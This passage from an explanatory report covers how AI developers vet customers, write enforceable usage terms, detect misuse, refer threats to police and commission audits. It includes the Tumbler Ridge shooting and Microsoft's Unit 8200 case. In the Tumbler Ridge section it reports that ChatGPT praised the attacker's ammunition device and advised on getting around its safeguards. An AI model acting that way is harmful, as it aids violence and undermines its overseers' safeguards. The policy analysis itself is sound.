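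A developer's commercial interests could also influence who gets access. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were among the launch partners for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and all three also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds. They had a strong claim to early access because so many people rely on their software, but a smaller cloud company might reasonably wonder whether it was excluded for security reasons. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a famous company can pass that test more easily than an equally trustworthy small one. OpenAI does say that buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

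In April OpenAI wrote that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" so that it would not decide arbitrarily who got access, and that it hoped to automate more of the process. Objective criteria and automation work best for checking identity, because a document is either genuine or not. Deciding whether someone is a legitimate defender with a good reason to develop attacks still takes some judgment, and the company making that judgment can gain or lose customers by it. If the company published how many applicants it rejects, by country and size of organisation, outsiders could look for favouritism without seeing the checks.

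### The US government as gatekeeper

Governments were involved in these programmes before any government told a developer whom to exclude. OpenAI said in May that conversations with cybersecurity and national security leaders in federal and state government had informed its approach. It had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute to test the model's abilities and safeguards.

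In June 2026, US export controls on foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. Anthropic might have been able to keep serving some customers if it had verified their identities, but Fable 5 was a public product, and checking every user's nationality would have been intrusive and slow. Many users also reach a model through a deployer's product, and the developer does not know their names.

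A government has good reasons to help decide who gets the most dangerous models. Its intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a hostile state, which a commercial identity check is unlikely to reveal. When a developer admits the wrong customer, the developer gets the revenue while the public bears much of the harm. A government can also apply the same rule to every developer, so that careful developers don't lose customers to careless ones.

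But a government has its own favourites and critics, and it can refuse access to a hospital in a rival country or to a newspaper for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI wrote of its own programme in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That objection applies at least as much to government officials, who would have to judge thousands of security teams whose work they do not know. Every week of delay would leave those teams without tools that attackers may get from an open model.

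Nationality is also a crude guide to risk. A foreign engineer at an American hospital may be defending the same computers as American colleagues, and an American citizen can commit fraud. A government that approves customers individually instead can take such differences into account, but it can also show favouritism more easily. Applicants would need published criteria, a deadline for the decision and an independent appeal.

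The developer would still need to run its own checks on customers the government had approved. Officials may know more about who a customer is, but only the developer or its cloud partner can see what the customer does with a hosted model, and an approved customer can still have its password stolen. The developer should also prepare for another sudden order. It could ask each vetted organisation to keep a list of the employees who use a restricted model, along with any facts about them that export law is likely to depend on. The organisation could then remove only the people an order covers, while the rest of its security team kept working.

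## Writing terms that can be enforced

A customer that passes vetting has usually promised to use the model only in certain ways, and the developer needs a clear right to act if the customer breaks that promise. That right comes from the developer's usage policy, a published list of forbidden and restricted uses, and from the contract or licence that makes the policy binding.

Under hosted access, the usage policy is part of a contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the policy, and a business accepts the terms by clicking or by starting to use the service. The business is responsible for all activity under its account. The people who use its product usually have no contract with the developer. xAI (2025), for example, made each customer responsible for its end users and ruled out any direct contract between xAI and those users. A developer that hosts its model can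 also change the rules for existing customers, and Anthropic has to give them only 30 days' notice.

A developer that releases open weights relies on a licence, which lets people copy and use the model on certain conditions. Meta put its usage policy into the licence for its Llama 2 model, and by 2024 more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried that licence.

### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had published the weights of their main model. Together, the policies banned 127 distinct uses. Anthropic banned 69 of these, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only six. All 30 developers banned illegal content, but only nine explicitly banned political uses such as campaigning, and only seven banned content related to weapons.

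These counts measure how much a developer spelled out, not how strict it was. More policies explicitly banned misinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material (21), but the general ban on illegal content would cover most of that material anyway. The difference is therefore weak evidence for Klyman's interpretation that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm.

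The differences cause problems for companies that offer models from several developers. Anthropic's policy agreed with those of six other developers on AWS in fewer than 60% of the categories, so AWS would have needed to enforce several quite different sets of rules. Klyman found little evidence that such companies had built the tools to do so.

Developers of open models banned slightly more uses on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20). One possible reason is that developers have little to lose by adding a ban they cannot enforce. They rarely learn of breaches, and if they did, they might not win in court. Their licences rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. If it does not, people who download the weights may not need the developer's permission to use them. Klyman also cites an argument that the restrictions become unenforceable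 when someone passes the model on, because that person has no duty to enforce them and the developer cannot sue the next recipient.

Usage restrictions in open model licences still have some effect. Klyman expects companies to comply because their lawyers dislike risk, and most individuals don't want to produce banned content. A licence can therefore discourage a bank from using a model for a forbidden purpose, but it is unlikely to deter a fraudster. Some developers impose no such restrictions. Mistral, for example, released Mixtral under a standard open-source licence, which by definition cannot restrict use.

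### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their policies in November 2026. The table compares their rules on four kinds of use.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No tracking people without their consent, including by facial recognition | No facial recognition databases without consent, and no live biometric identification in public places |
| Police work | No making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge or arrest | Only with OpenAI's approval, and no predicting crime solely from profiling or personal traits |
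| Weapons | No designing, producing or testing weapons, and no software for targeting or fire control | No developing, procuring or using weapons |
| High-stakes decisions about people | A qualified person must review the model's recommendation, and the person affected must know that AI was involved | No automation without human review |

Anthropic's standard policy would therefore bar a police force from using a model to suggest which tips to investigate, but the force could apply to OpenAI for approval. The two companies also differ on who may review a high-stakes decision. Suppose a lender has a junior clerk approve the model's decision on each loan. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require human review, which the clerk's approval might satisfy, but Anthropic requires a reviewer with the training or experience to evaluate the model's output. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, bans "high-stakes automated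 decisions" that affect a person's safety, rights or well-being, so the lender would have to work out whether a decision still counts as automated if the clerk approves it.

Klyman's survey found that Google had no explicit ban on weapons but did ban tracking people without their consent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), revised after the survey, begins with a ban on "dangerous or illegal activities". A rule that depends on legality is easy to extend to new crimes, but it permits harmful uses where they are legal, unless another rule forbids them.

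Some rules have become much more precise since 2024. Meta's Llama 2 policy banned uses related to operating "heavy machinery" that put people at risk of injury, but it didn't define "heavy machinery". Klyman pointed out that a robotics company might break this rule just by using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Anthropic now lists the physical actions it is concerned about, such as moving a press or lift that could strike someone. It allows them if a qualified person can watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and if something other than the model enforces limits on speed and force.

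Anthropic has also widened its rules on high-stakes decisions. Its 2025 *Usage Policy Update* applied them to "consumer-facing use cases", but they now apply to any customer whose model recommends, for example, whom to hire or evict. Anthropic exempts some decisions that wholly favour the person affected, so an insurer can let the model approve a claim in full but not reject one.

Until November 2022, OpenAI approved uses in advance by requiring customers to register their applications. It then switched to monitoring for violations. It now requires approval again for customers with national security, intelligence or law enforcement purposes, and for companies that give others direct access to its models.

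### The parts of an enforceable restriction

A restriction should describe an act that both the developer and the deployer can recognise. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and gives examples of what OpenAI permits and prohibits. A numerical limit can make a rule even clearer. In 2024 the developer AI21 banned customers from automatically posting the model's output anywhere that more than 100 people might see it.

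The restriction should also bind someone who can prevent the harm. Klyman argues that it may make sense to hold users responsible if they spread self-harm content maliciously, but not if they are in danger themselves and turn to a chatbot for help. A rule against asking for such content will not protect people in crisis, so the developer should instead require the company that runs the chatbot to test how it responds to them.

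Next, the developer needs evidence. Its own logs may be missing or incomplete, so the contract should require the customer to keep records too. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. This requirement helps only after Anthropic has a reason to suspect a problem.

A developer's terms can require deployers to report incidents. Anthropic requires customers to tell it promptly if they believe someone has compromised their account, and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar rule about unauthorised access. These duties cover intruders, but not a deployer's own clients who misuse the product. The Center for American Progress's *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) reviewed the policies of six large developers and found that OpenAI and Microsoft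 did not require deployers to forward the abuse reports they received. When Snapchat's users reported a bad answer from its chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, the report went to Snapchat. A deployer has little reason to pass on evidence of its own violations, so a developer could promise lighter penalties for breaches that the deployer reports itself.

A right to inspect a deployer's records goes further, because the developer no longer has to accept the deployer's account of them. Inspecting every deployer would be far too expensive, but a developer could reserve the right for those whose misuse would do the most harm. If a deployer's records are confidential, an independent examiner could read them and report only breaches of the terms to the developer.

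When a deployer has customers of its own, the developer also needs a flow-down clause, which requires the deployer to impose the same restrictions on them. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers may not permit their end users to violate OpenAI's policies. A stronger clause would also require the deployer to write the restrictions into its own customer contracts and act when a customer breaks them. Otherwise, the deployer's customers may have no contractual duty to follow the restrictions.

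Finally, the developer needs a remedy short of ending the contract, because a deployer may serve thousands of people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice to terminate for a breach, and the customer can keep the contract by fixing the problem in that time. But Anthropic can suspend all or part of the service as soon as it reasonably believes that a customer or its users are violating the policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is more precise in that it lets OpenAI ask a customer to suspend a single end user's account, and suspend the account directly if the customer fails to act promptly.

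Both companies also require customers to pay when a third party brings a legal claim against the developer over use that broke the rules. This gives large customers a good reason to be careful, but it matters less to small ones that could not afford to pay.

### Rewriting a vague clause

Imagine a company that sells security software to landlords and uses a hosted model to analyse video from their buildings. Its contract with the developer contains this clause:

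> The customer shall not use the service for inappropriate surveillance and shall take reasonable steps to ensure responsible use by its clients.

One landlord uses the software to find out which tenants attend meetings about a rent strike. The company could argue that watching the lobby of a private building is appropriate. The developer would probably never hear about it, and the landlord hasn't agreed to any terms. Even if a tenant complained to the developer, its only clear remedy would be to end its contract with the company, which would also cut off every other landlord.

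The developer could write the following terms instead:

1. The customer may not use the service to identify a person, or to follow a person's movements or associations, without that person's recorded consent. It may count people without identifying them.
2. The customer must put this restriction into its contract with every client, and must suspend any client that it has good reason to believe has broken it.
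3. For each client, the customer must keep a record for 12 months of the features in use, the searches made and the consents obtained. It must give the developer these records within five working days of a request.
4. The customer must report any suspected breach, including a complaint from a member of the public, within 72 hours of learning of it.
5. Once a year, and after any credible report of a breach, the developer may appoint an independent examiner to inspect the records and test the product.
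6. If the developer reasonably suspects a breach, it may at once suspend the feature or client concerned. It must give its reasons and review the suspension within ten working days. It may terminate the contract only if the customer does not fix the breach within 30 days.

The first term resolves the dispute about the lobby, because the landlord identified tenants without their consent. The second term binds the landlord through the landlord's contract with the software company. If a tenant complains to the company, the developer should hear about it within three days and can then ask for the landlord's searches. The developer can suspend that landlord without suspending other landlords.

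These terms still leave some gaps. The software company could hide the complaint or alter the records, although the examiner might discover this. If the tenants don't know that the landlord is tracking them, nobody will complain. The landlord could also export the video and identify people with another company's software, which these terms don't cover. Finally, enforcement depends on the developer being willing to suspend a paying client.

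The new terms are also more burdensome. The software company has to store sensitive records about the people the clause protects, so it should restrict access to them and delete them on time. A company with three employees might reasonably refuse these terms for a product that only counts visitors. For that product, the developer could keep the first two terms and drop the annual inspection.

### How enforcement still fails

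Even the current policies contain terms that reasonable people could interpret differently. OpenAI bans AI tools that give advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" high-stakes recommendations. An insurer might employ a doctor who confirms 400 of the model's claim denials in an eight-hour day, and insist that 72 seconds for each is a meaningful review. A developer could ask how often the doctor overrules the model. If the doctor has never done so in thousands of cases, the review is probably a formality.

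But a policy with no general terms would miss harms that nobody foresaw. Klyman notes that catch-all bans make policies more adaptable. It makes sense to write precise rules for known dangers and a general rule for the rest. When a developer enforces the general rule, it should start with a warning unless the harm is serious, because the customer may have read the rule differently in good faith.

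A developer may also fail to learn of breaches. According to Klyman, Google had disclosed by 2024 that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. With so many users, it seems more likely that Google missed violations or dealt with them under other rules than that nobody broke the policy. Google now uses automated systems and human review to find misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page.

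A developer that earns a tenth of its revenue from one customer will be inclined to accept that customer's explanation, much as NSO had reasons to keep its government clients. A developer can also change the rule. Klyman cites a report that OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Partial remedies help because a developer is more likely to switch off one feature than to give up the account. It also helps if the staff who decide on suspensions are not paid based on sales.

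The last problem is that developers can grant exceptions in private. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some restrictions after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example. Exceptions are sometimes justified, since a rule for the general public may be wrong for a public body with its own legal duties. But the contracts are usually secret, so outsiders who read the published policy may believe a developer forbids something it has already allowed. A developer could publish the number of exceptions and the rules they affect without naming the customers.

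### Whether companies should write the rules

Klyman's more basic objection is that nobody elected these companies to decide how people may use a general-purpose technology. Developers write their policies without input from users, largely to reduce their own legal and reputational risks. Individuals have to accept the terms, although large customers can negotiate exceptions. The people who lose out may have little influence. For example, a ban on sexual content stops sex workers from using a chatbot to answer clients, which might have spared them some harassment. Bans on drug-related content can hinder organisations that help addicts use drugs more safely.

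The usual reply is that every supplier chooses what it sells. A printer can turn down a pamphlet without claiming to govern anyone, and the customer can go to another printer. AI customers have had some choice too, since 21 of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey did not explicitly ban political content. The reply is weaker when only a few companies sell the best models, or when developers copy one another's rules, as Klyman found many did. Most people then can't use AI for a purpose that every leading developer forbids, even though no legislature banned it.

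Another reply is that the law is slow, and a developer that waited for it would have to sell to customers it expects to do harm. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but does not require them to ban any particular use or enforce their policies. Government rules are also not always better. China's guidance lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including "subvert[ing] state power", and Baidu and DeepSeek forbid users from damaging "the honor and interests of the state".

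The case for private rules is strongest when they prevent serious harm to people who never agreed to the risk, such as the tenants in the example above. It is much weaker when a developer forbids something that is legal and affects only consenting adults, especially if the developer mainly wants to avoid embarrassment. Developers should be able to explain such rules and let customers challenge decisions under them. Of 14 developers that Klyman and colleagues examined in 2024, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for enforcement. OpenAI now lets anyone who thinks it has made a mistake appeal, but it decides those appeals itself.

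## Detecting misuse and responding to it

A contract can let a developer suspend a customer that breaks the rules, but the developer first has to detect the breach. Under hosted access, most of its evidence comes from the requests, and a large developer receives too many for people to read. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Software therefore searches the requests first, and people examine what it finds.

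### From signal to decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems analyse what people write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, which sort content into likely harmful and likely harmless, and others compare files with digital fingerprints of known material. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged activity with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer study. Staff investigate a few cases that suggest serious real-world harm in more depth, rating the risk against structured criteria.

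Reviewers need this context because many requests fall into what OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls a "gray zone", where the same words can be innocent or abusive. They may also need to look beyond a single account. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tied more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to copy its model. A reviewer who saw only one of those accounts might have thought its owner was just a heavy user. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists identifying who is behind the activity as a separate step, which its investigators take where the evidence allows.

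ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, so OpenAI can follow a user from one conversation to the next. A developer sees less when people use its model through a deployer's product. For example, a language school might offer an app that helps students write letters in English. One student could use it to write affectionate letters to dozens of strangers, planning to ask them for money later. No single letter would break a rule, and the developer would receive them all mixed with thousands of others from the school's account.

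| Step | What the developer can do | What only the school can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a signal | Recognise wording it has seen in fraud elsewhere | Notice that the student pays with other people's cards |
| Review the account | Compare the app's traffic with its stated purpose | Tell which letters came from the same student |
| Investigate | Search other customers' traffic for similar letters | Check who the student is and ask him to explain |
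| Decide | Block such letters, or suspend the school | Close the student's account and keep him from rejoining |

The school could narrow this gap without giving the developer any names by attaching a code to each request that identifies the student only by that code. The developer could then see that one person wrote all the letters and refuse further requests with that code. But the developer would still depend on the school to investigate the student and stop him from signing up again under a new code.

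The developer would depend on the school even more if it stored none of the requests or had supplied the model as a private installation.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so most of the accounts that even an accurate detector flags will belong to honest people. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones.

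| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged accounts are malicious. A developer that banned every flagged account automatically would cut off 11 honest customers for each malicious one. The damage would be worse if some of those customers were deployers, because their users would lose the service too.

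Human review makes bans much more accurate. If reviewers recognise 95% of the malicious accounts in the flagged group and misjudge 2% of the honest ones, the developer bans 855 malicious accounts and about 200 honest ones, so 81% of its bans are correct. At ten minutes per account, the review takes about 1,800 hours, or roughly a working year for one person. The same review for ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would take about 90 working years, and the developer would need to repeat it regularly. Developers are therefore strongly tempted to let software make the decision.

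Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more offenders. If a detector caught 99% of malicious accounts instead of 90%, the malicious share of flagged accounts would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the portion of honest accounts it wrongly flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise that share from 8% to 47%.

Automatic bans are easier to defend when the signal almost never has an innocent explanation, such as an exact match with a known image of child abuse. They also make more sense in a group where misuse is common. Suppose 1 in 100 accounts that share a payment card with a known fraudster is malicious. About 90% of the accounts the same detector flags in that group will then be malicious. In other cases, the software should do something easy to undo, such as blocking one request, until a person has looked at the account.

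A developer also doesn't know its detector's true error rates. Reviewers can count the false alarms by checking the flagged accounts, but the 100 accounts the detector missed are among almost 10 million others. If reviewers checked 10,000 unflagged accounts at random, they would probably find none of the 100.

### What the threat reports disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on misuse they have found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, a group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

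Attackers can also exploit an honest customer's access. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole an organisation's AI access keys through its software suppliers, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarising a Google report, says that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and credentials more than doubled in 2026.

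At one software company, the same criminals went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. A developer that takes three weeks to notice a stolen key can therefore prevent later attacks but not the early ones.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, used to write social media posts criticising American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI banned both groups but did not disclose how many accounts they contained or how long it took to find them. Most of the posts it identified attracted little or no attention.

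In October OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how the Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. Much of what the centre published seemed to be the staff's own research, written without AI. A detector that looked only for harmful text would not have flagged that work.

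Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for May draws on Google's Gemini models and on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, so Google can also find attacks that used another company's AI. Google also announced the first case it had found of an attacker with a working exploit that it believed AI had developed for an unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for November reports that attackers were increasingly using groups of AI agents that work with little supervision.

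Figures for banned accounts are harder to interpret than the cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Anthropic can ban people for breaking any of its terms, including its rules on where Claude is available, so the total does not measure serious misuse. A rise might mean that more people were misusing Claude or that Anthropic had become better at catching them.

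These reports include only misuse that someone found. The reports may also over-represent careless offenders. The operators in one of OpenAI's June cases uploaded their own work reports to ChatGPT, including their plans for avoiding detection on social media. More discreet operators would have left investigators much less evidence. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has identified and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial reason to publicise a foreign campaign against them, although it acknowledged that the campaign had little effect.

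A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing its findings with those of outsiders. For example, if outsiders report 50 fraud rings and the developer had already found 20 of them, it may be finding about 40% of all fraud rings. If it has found 300 in total, there may be about 750 (300 ÷ 0.4). The true number is probably higher, because outsiders are likely to notice the conspicuous rings, which are also easier for the developer to find. Even so, publishing this overlap and the typical time from first misuse to ban would be more informative than publishing another count of closed accounts.

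### Choosing a response

A developer that confirms misuse can warn the customer, restrict or suspend its access, or end the contract. The developer can also tell other developers or the police. It does not have to try the milder measures first. A warning suits a company that has probably misunderstood a rule, but it would give a fraud ring time to move its work elsewhere.

Restrictions and suspensions are useful while the facts are unclear, because the developer can reverse them. For example, the developer might turn off one feature or lower a customer's usage limit. When an intruder has stolen a customer's key, the developer should disable it at once and replace it quickly, because the customer is a victim. Ending the contract makes sense when the customer is responsible and unlikely to change. Even then, the people behind the account may come back, as a probable Russian influence operation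 did in a case OpenAI reported in 2025.

Investigators sometimes have a reason to wait, since they can learn more about a group while it believes nobody is watching. But the delay harms the group's victims. The developer should wait only if it can block the harmful requests in the meantime.

Sharing information about misuse with other companies helps because each company often sees only part of what an offender is doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders seldom stay on one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation of a Cambodian scam group. OpenAI later shared further signals with other companies and the authorities.

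Sharing information about misuse can also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly names someone as a fraudster and the others ban that person without checking, a successful appeal to the first developer will not restore the other accounts. It is safer to share technical signs, such as the web addresses a scam uses, and let each company investigate for itself. A developer that reverses a decision should also tell the others.

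### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Its abuse detection had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

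OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, was relying on press reports, but OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral.

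The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban removed the account OpenAI knew about but did not warn anyone who might have intervened. The model may also have failed. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised a device the attacker made for ammunition and advised the attacker on getting around its safeguards.

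Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. But the requirement that violence be imminent was badly suited to this case, because the shooting was eight months away. Someone planning an attack may talk about it long before choosing a date, when others have the most time to help or intervene. A better rule would be for the developer to refer any credible plan for serious violence to the police, and to call faster the more urgent the plan is.

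OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this. Its reviewers no longer expect a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April, however, OpenAI still described the standard as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

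OpenAI had begun revising its criteria some months before the letter, but O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts it had closed under the old criteria. A developer that lowers its threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, if it still has the records, because the people involved may be as dangerous as those who meet the new threshold.

The main argument against a lower threshold is that it exposes many harmless people to the police. Suppose one in 10 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 90 people, is planning a mass killing. With the error rates used earlier, the detector would flag 81 of them and about 900,000 harmless users. If reviewers then misjudged one in 1,000 of those harmless users, OpenAI would refer about 900 of them to the police, along with at most 81 dangerous people.

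Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm on each side. On average, a referral does more good than harm if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the person is planning an attack, q the chance that the police would then prevent it, H the harm of the attack, and C the harm of referring someone harmless. If an attack is 5,000 times as bad as a needless referral and the police would prevent one attack in five, the developer should refer anyone whose p is above about 0.1%. In the example, p is only 0.009% when the software flags an account but about 8% after human review. These invented figures support referring people after a careful review but not on the strength of an automated flag.

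Privacy advocates could reasonably reply that C is larger than it looks. A police visit can frighten a young person, as OpenAI has pointed out, and a visit to someone in a mental health crisis can turn violent. Some people also describe violent thoughts to a chatbot because they want help resisting them, and they may stop doing so if they expect to be reported. OpenAI has given weight to such concerns in self-harm cases. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company as saying that it does not refer these cases to the police, out of respect for privacy.

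A voluntary referral also bypasses the usual legal check on police access to private messages. When a government asks for user data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. When OpenAI contacts the police itself, its own staff judge the danger, and the user may never learn of it. Although a company should still report a credible plan to kill people, this objection justifies sending the police only what they need to assess the danger, and publishing how many referrals the company makes and how many turn out to be mistaken.

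Companies can also alert a relative or friend instead of the police. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. These measures would help some people in crisis, if they have a responsible relative or friend. When the user is talking to a deployer's product, the developer may not know whom to contact. The contract should therefore specify who assesses a threat and who contacts the police, so that neither company waits for the other.

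OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Outsiders still have trouble examining the decision. In October OpenAI went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

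OpenAI also tried to keep the attacker's conversations sealed in the lawsuits that victims, families and the province have brought against it. On 3 December a US judge ordered most of the conversations released, noting that the province opposed sealing and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in them. Sealing them would also have hidden OpenAI's own mistakes, though a company can have good reasons to resist publishing any user's conversations.

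### When outsiders detect the misuse

Microsoft learned about one of its most serious misuse cases from journalists. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

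Microsoft then opened a second review with outside lawyers. It examined its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, but did not read the unit's files, because it had promised its customers privacy. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not get itself.

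The withdrawal stopped the unit from using those services and showed that a large company would act against a military customer, but it did not destroy the recordings or end the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work, continued.

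Microsoft could have noticed some of the signs earlier without reading anyone's files. It had records of how much storage the military was using and which services it had bought, and some Microsoft staff had worked with the military. A supplier that sees an intelligence agency storing an unusual amount of data can ask what the data is for, although the agency may lie or refuse to answer.

Developers should also make it easy for employees, journalists and victims to report misuse. Even when a report is credible, deciding what to do during the investigation is difficult. If Microsoft had frozen the storage in August, the unit could not have moved the recordings. But freezing a military customer's data because of a press report could endanger people if the report is wrong, so the supplier and customer would need to agree in their contract when the supplier may do this.

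## Having deployers and developers audited

A supplier that has promised its customers privacy, as Microsoft had, may still learn of misuse through an independent audit. The auditor, which neither built nor uses the system, examines it against a stated standard and has access to evidence.

An audit can also cover facts that don't appear in the developer's logs of what a deployer asks a model and what the model answers, such as whether a doctor read the file before confirming a denied claim or whether former employees can still log in. When the model runs in a private installation, an audit may be the developer's only evidence apart from what the deployer chooses to report. But an annual audit will not stop a fraud that takes three weeks, so a developer that can monitor a deployer should keep doing so.

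### What auditors examine

An auditor can examine the model, the developer's safeguards or the deployer's conduct. An audit of the model tests what it can do and how it tends to behave. An audit of the safeguards tests whether the filters, account checks and security work as the developer says. A deployer can still misuse a model that passes every test, for example by using it to track tenants. An audit of conduct therefore checks whether the deployer uses the model as it promised and controls the people who work with it.

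Most AI auditing concerns models and their developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of the leading models as of December 2025. These mostly tested models' capabilities and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception. Few covered safeguards or how the developer managed risk. Most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and developers took part voluntarily.

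The paper, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes much deeper audits of developers but leaves out companies that only deploy other people's models. It gives two reasons for starting with developers: an improvement to a model benefits every product built on it, and an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. The second reason applies only to some questions, such as whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice. An auditor can find out whether a bank's staff share passwords without knowing anything about the model.

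Some of the clearest audits of deployers' conduct concern public bodies, because governments already employ auditors who can demand records. In April 2025 New York's State Comptroller reported on four state agencies that used AI. The auditors found unclear policies, a lack of training and confusion over which tools counted as AI, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reports that the state had no inventory of its AI, even though it used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls and catch fraudulent licence applications.

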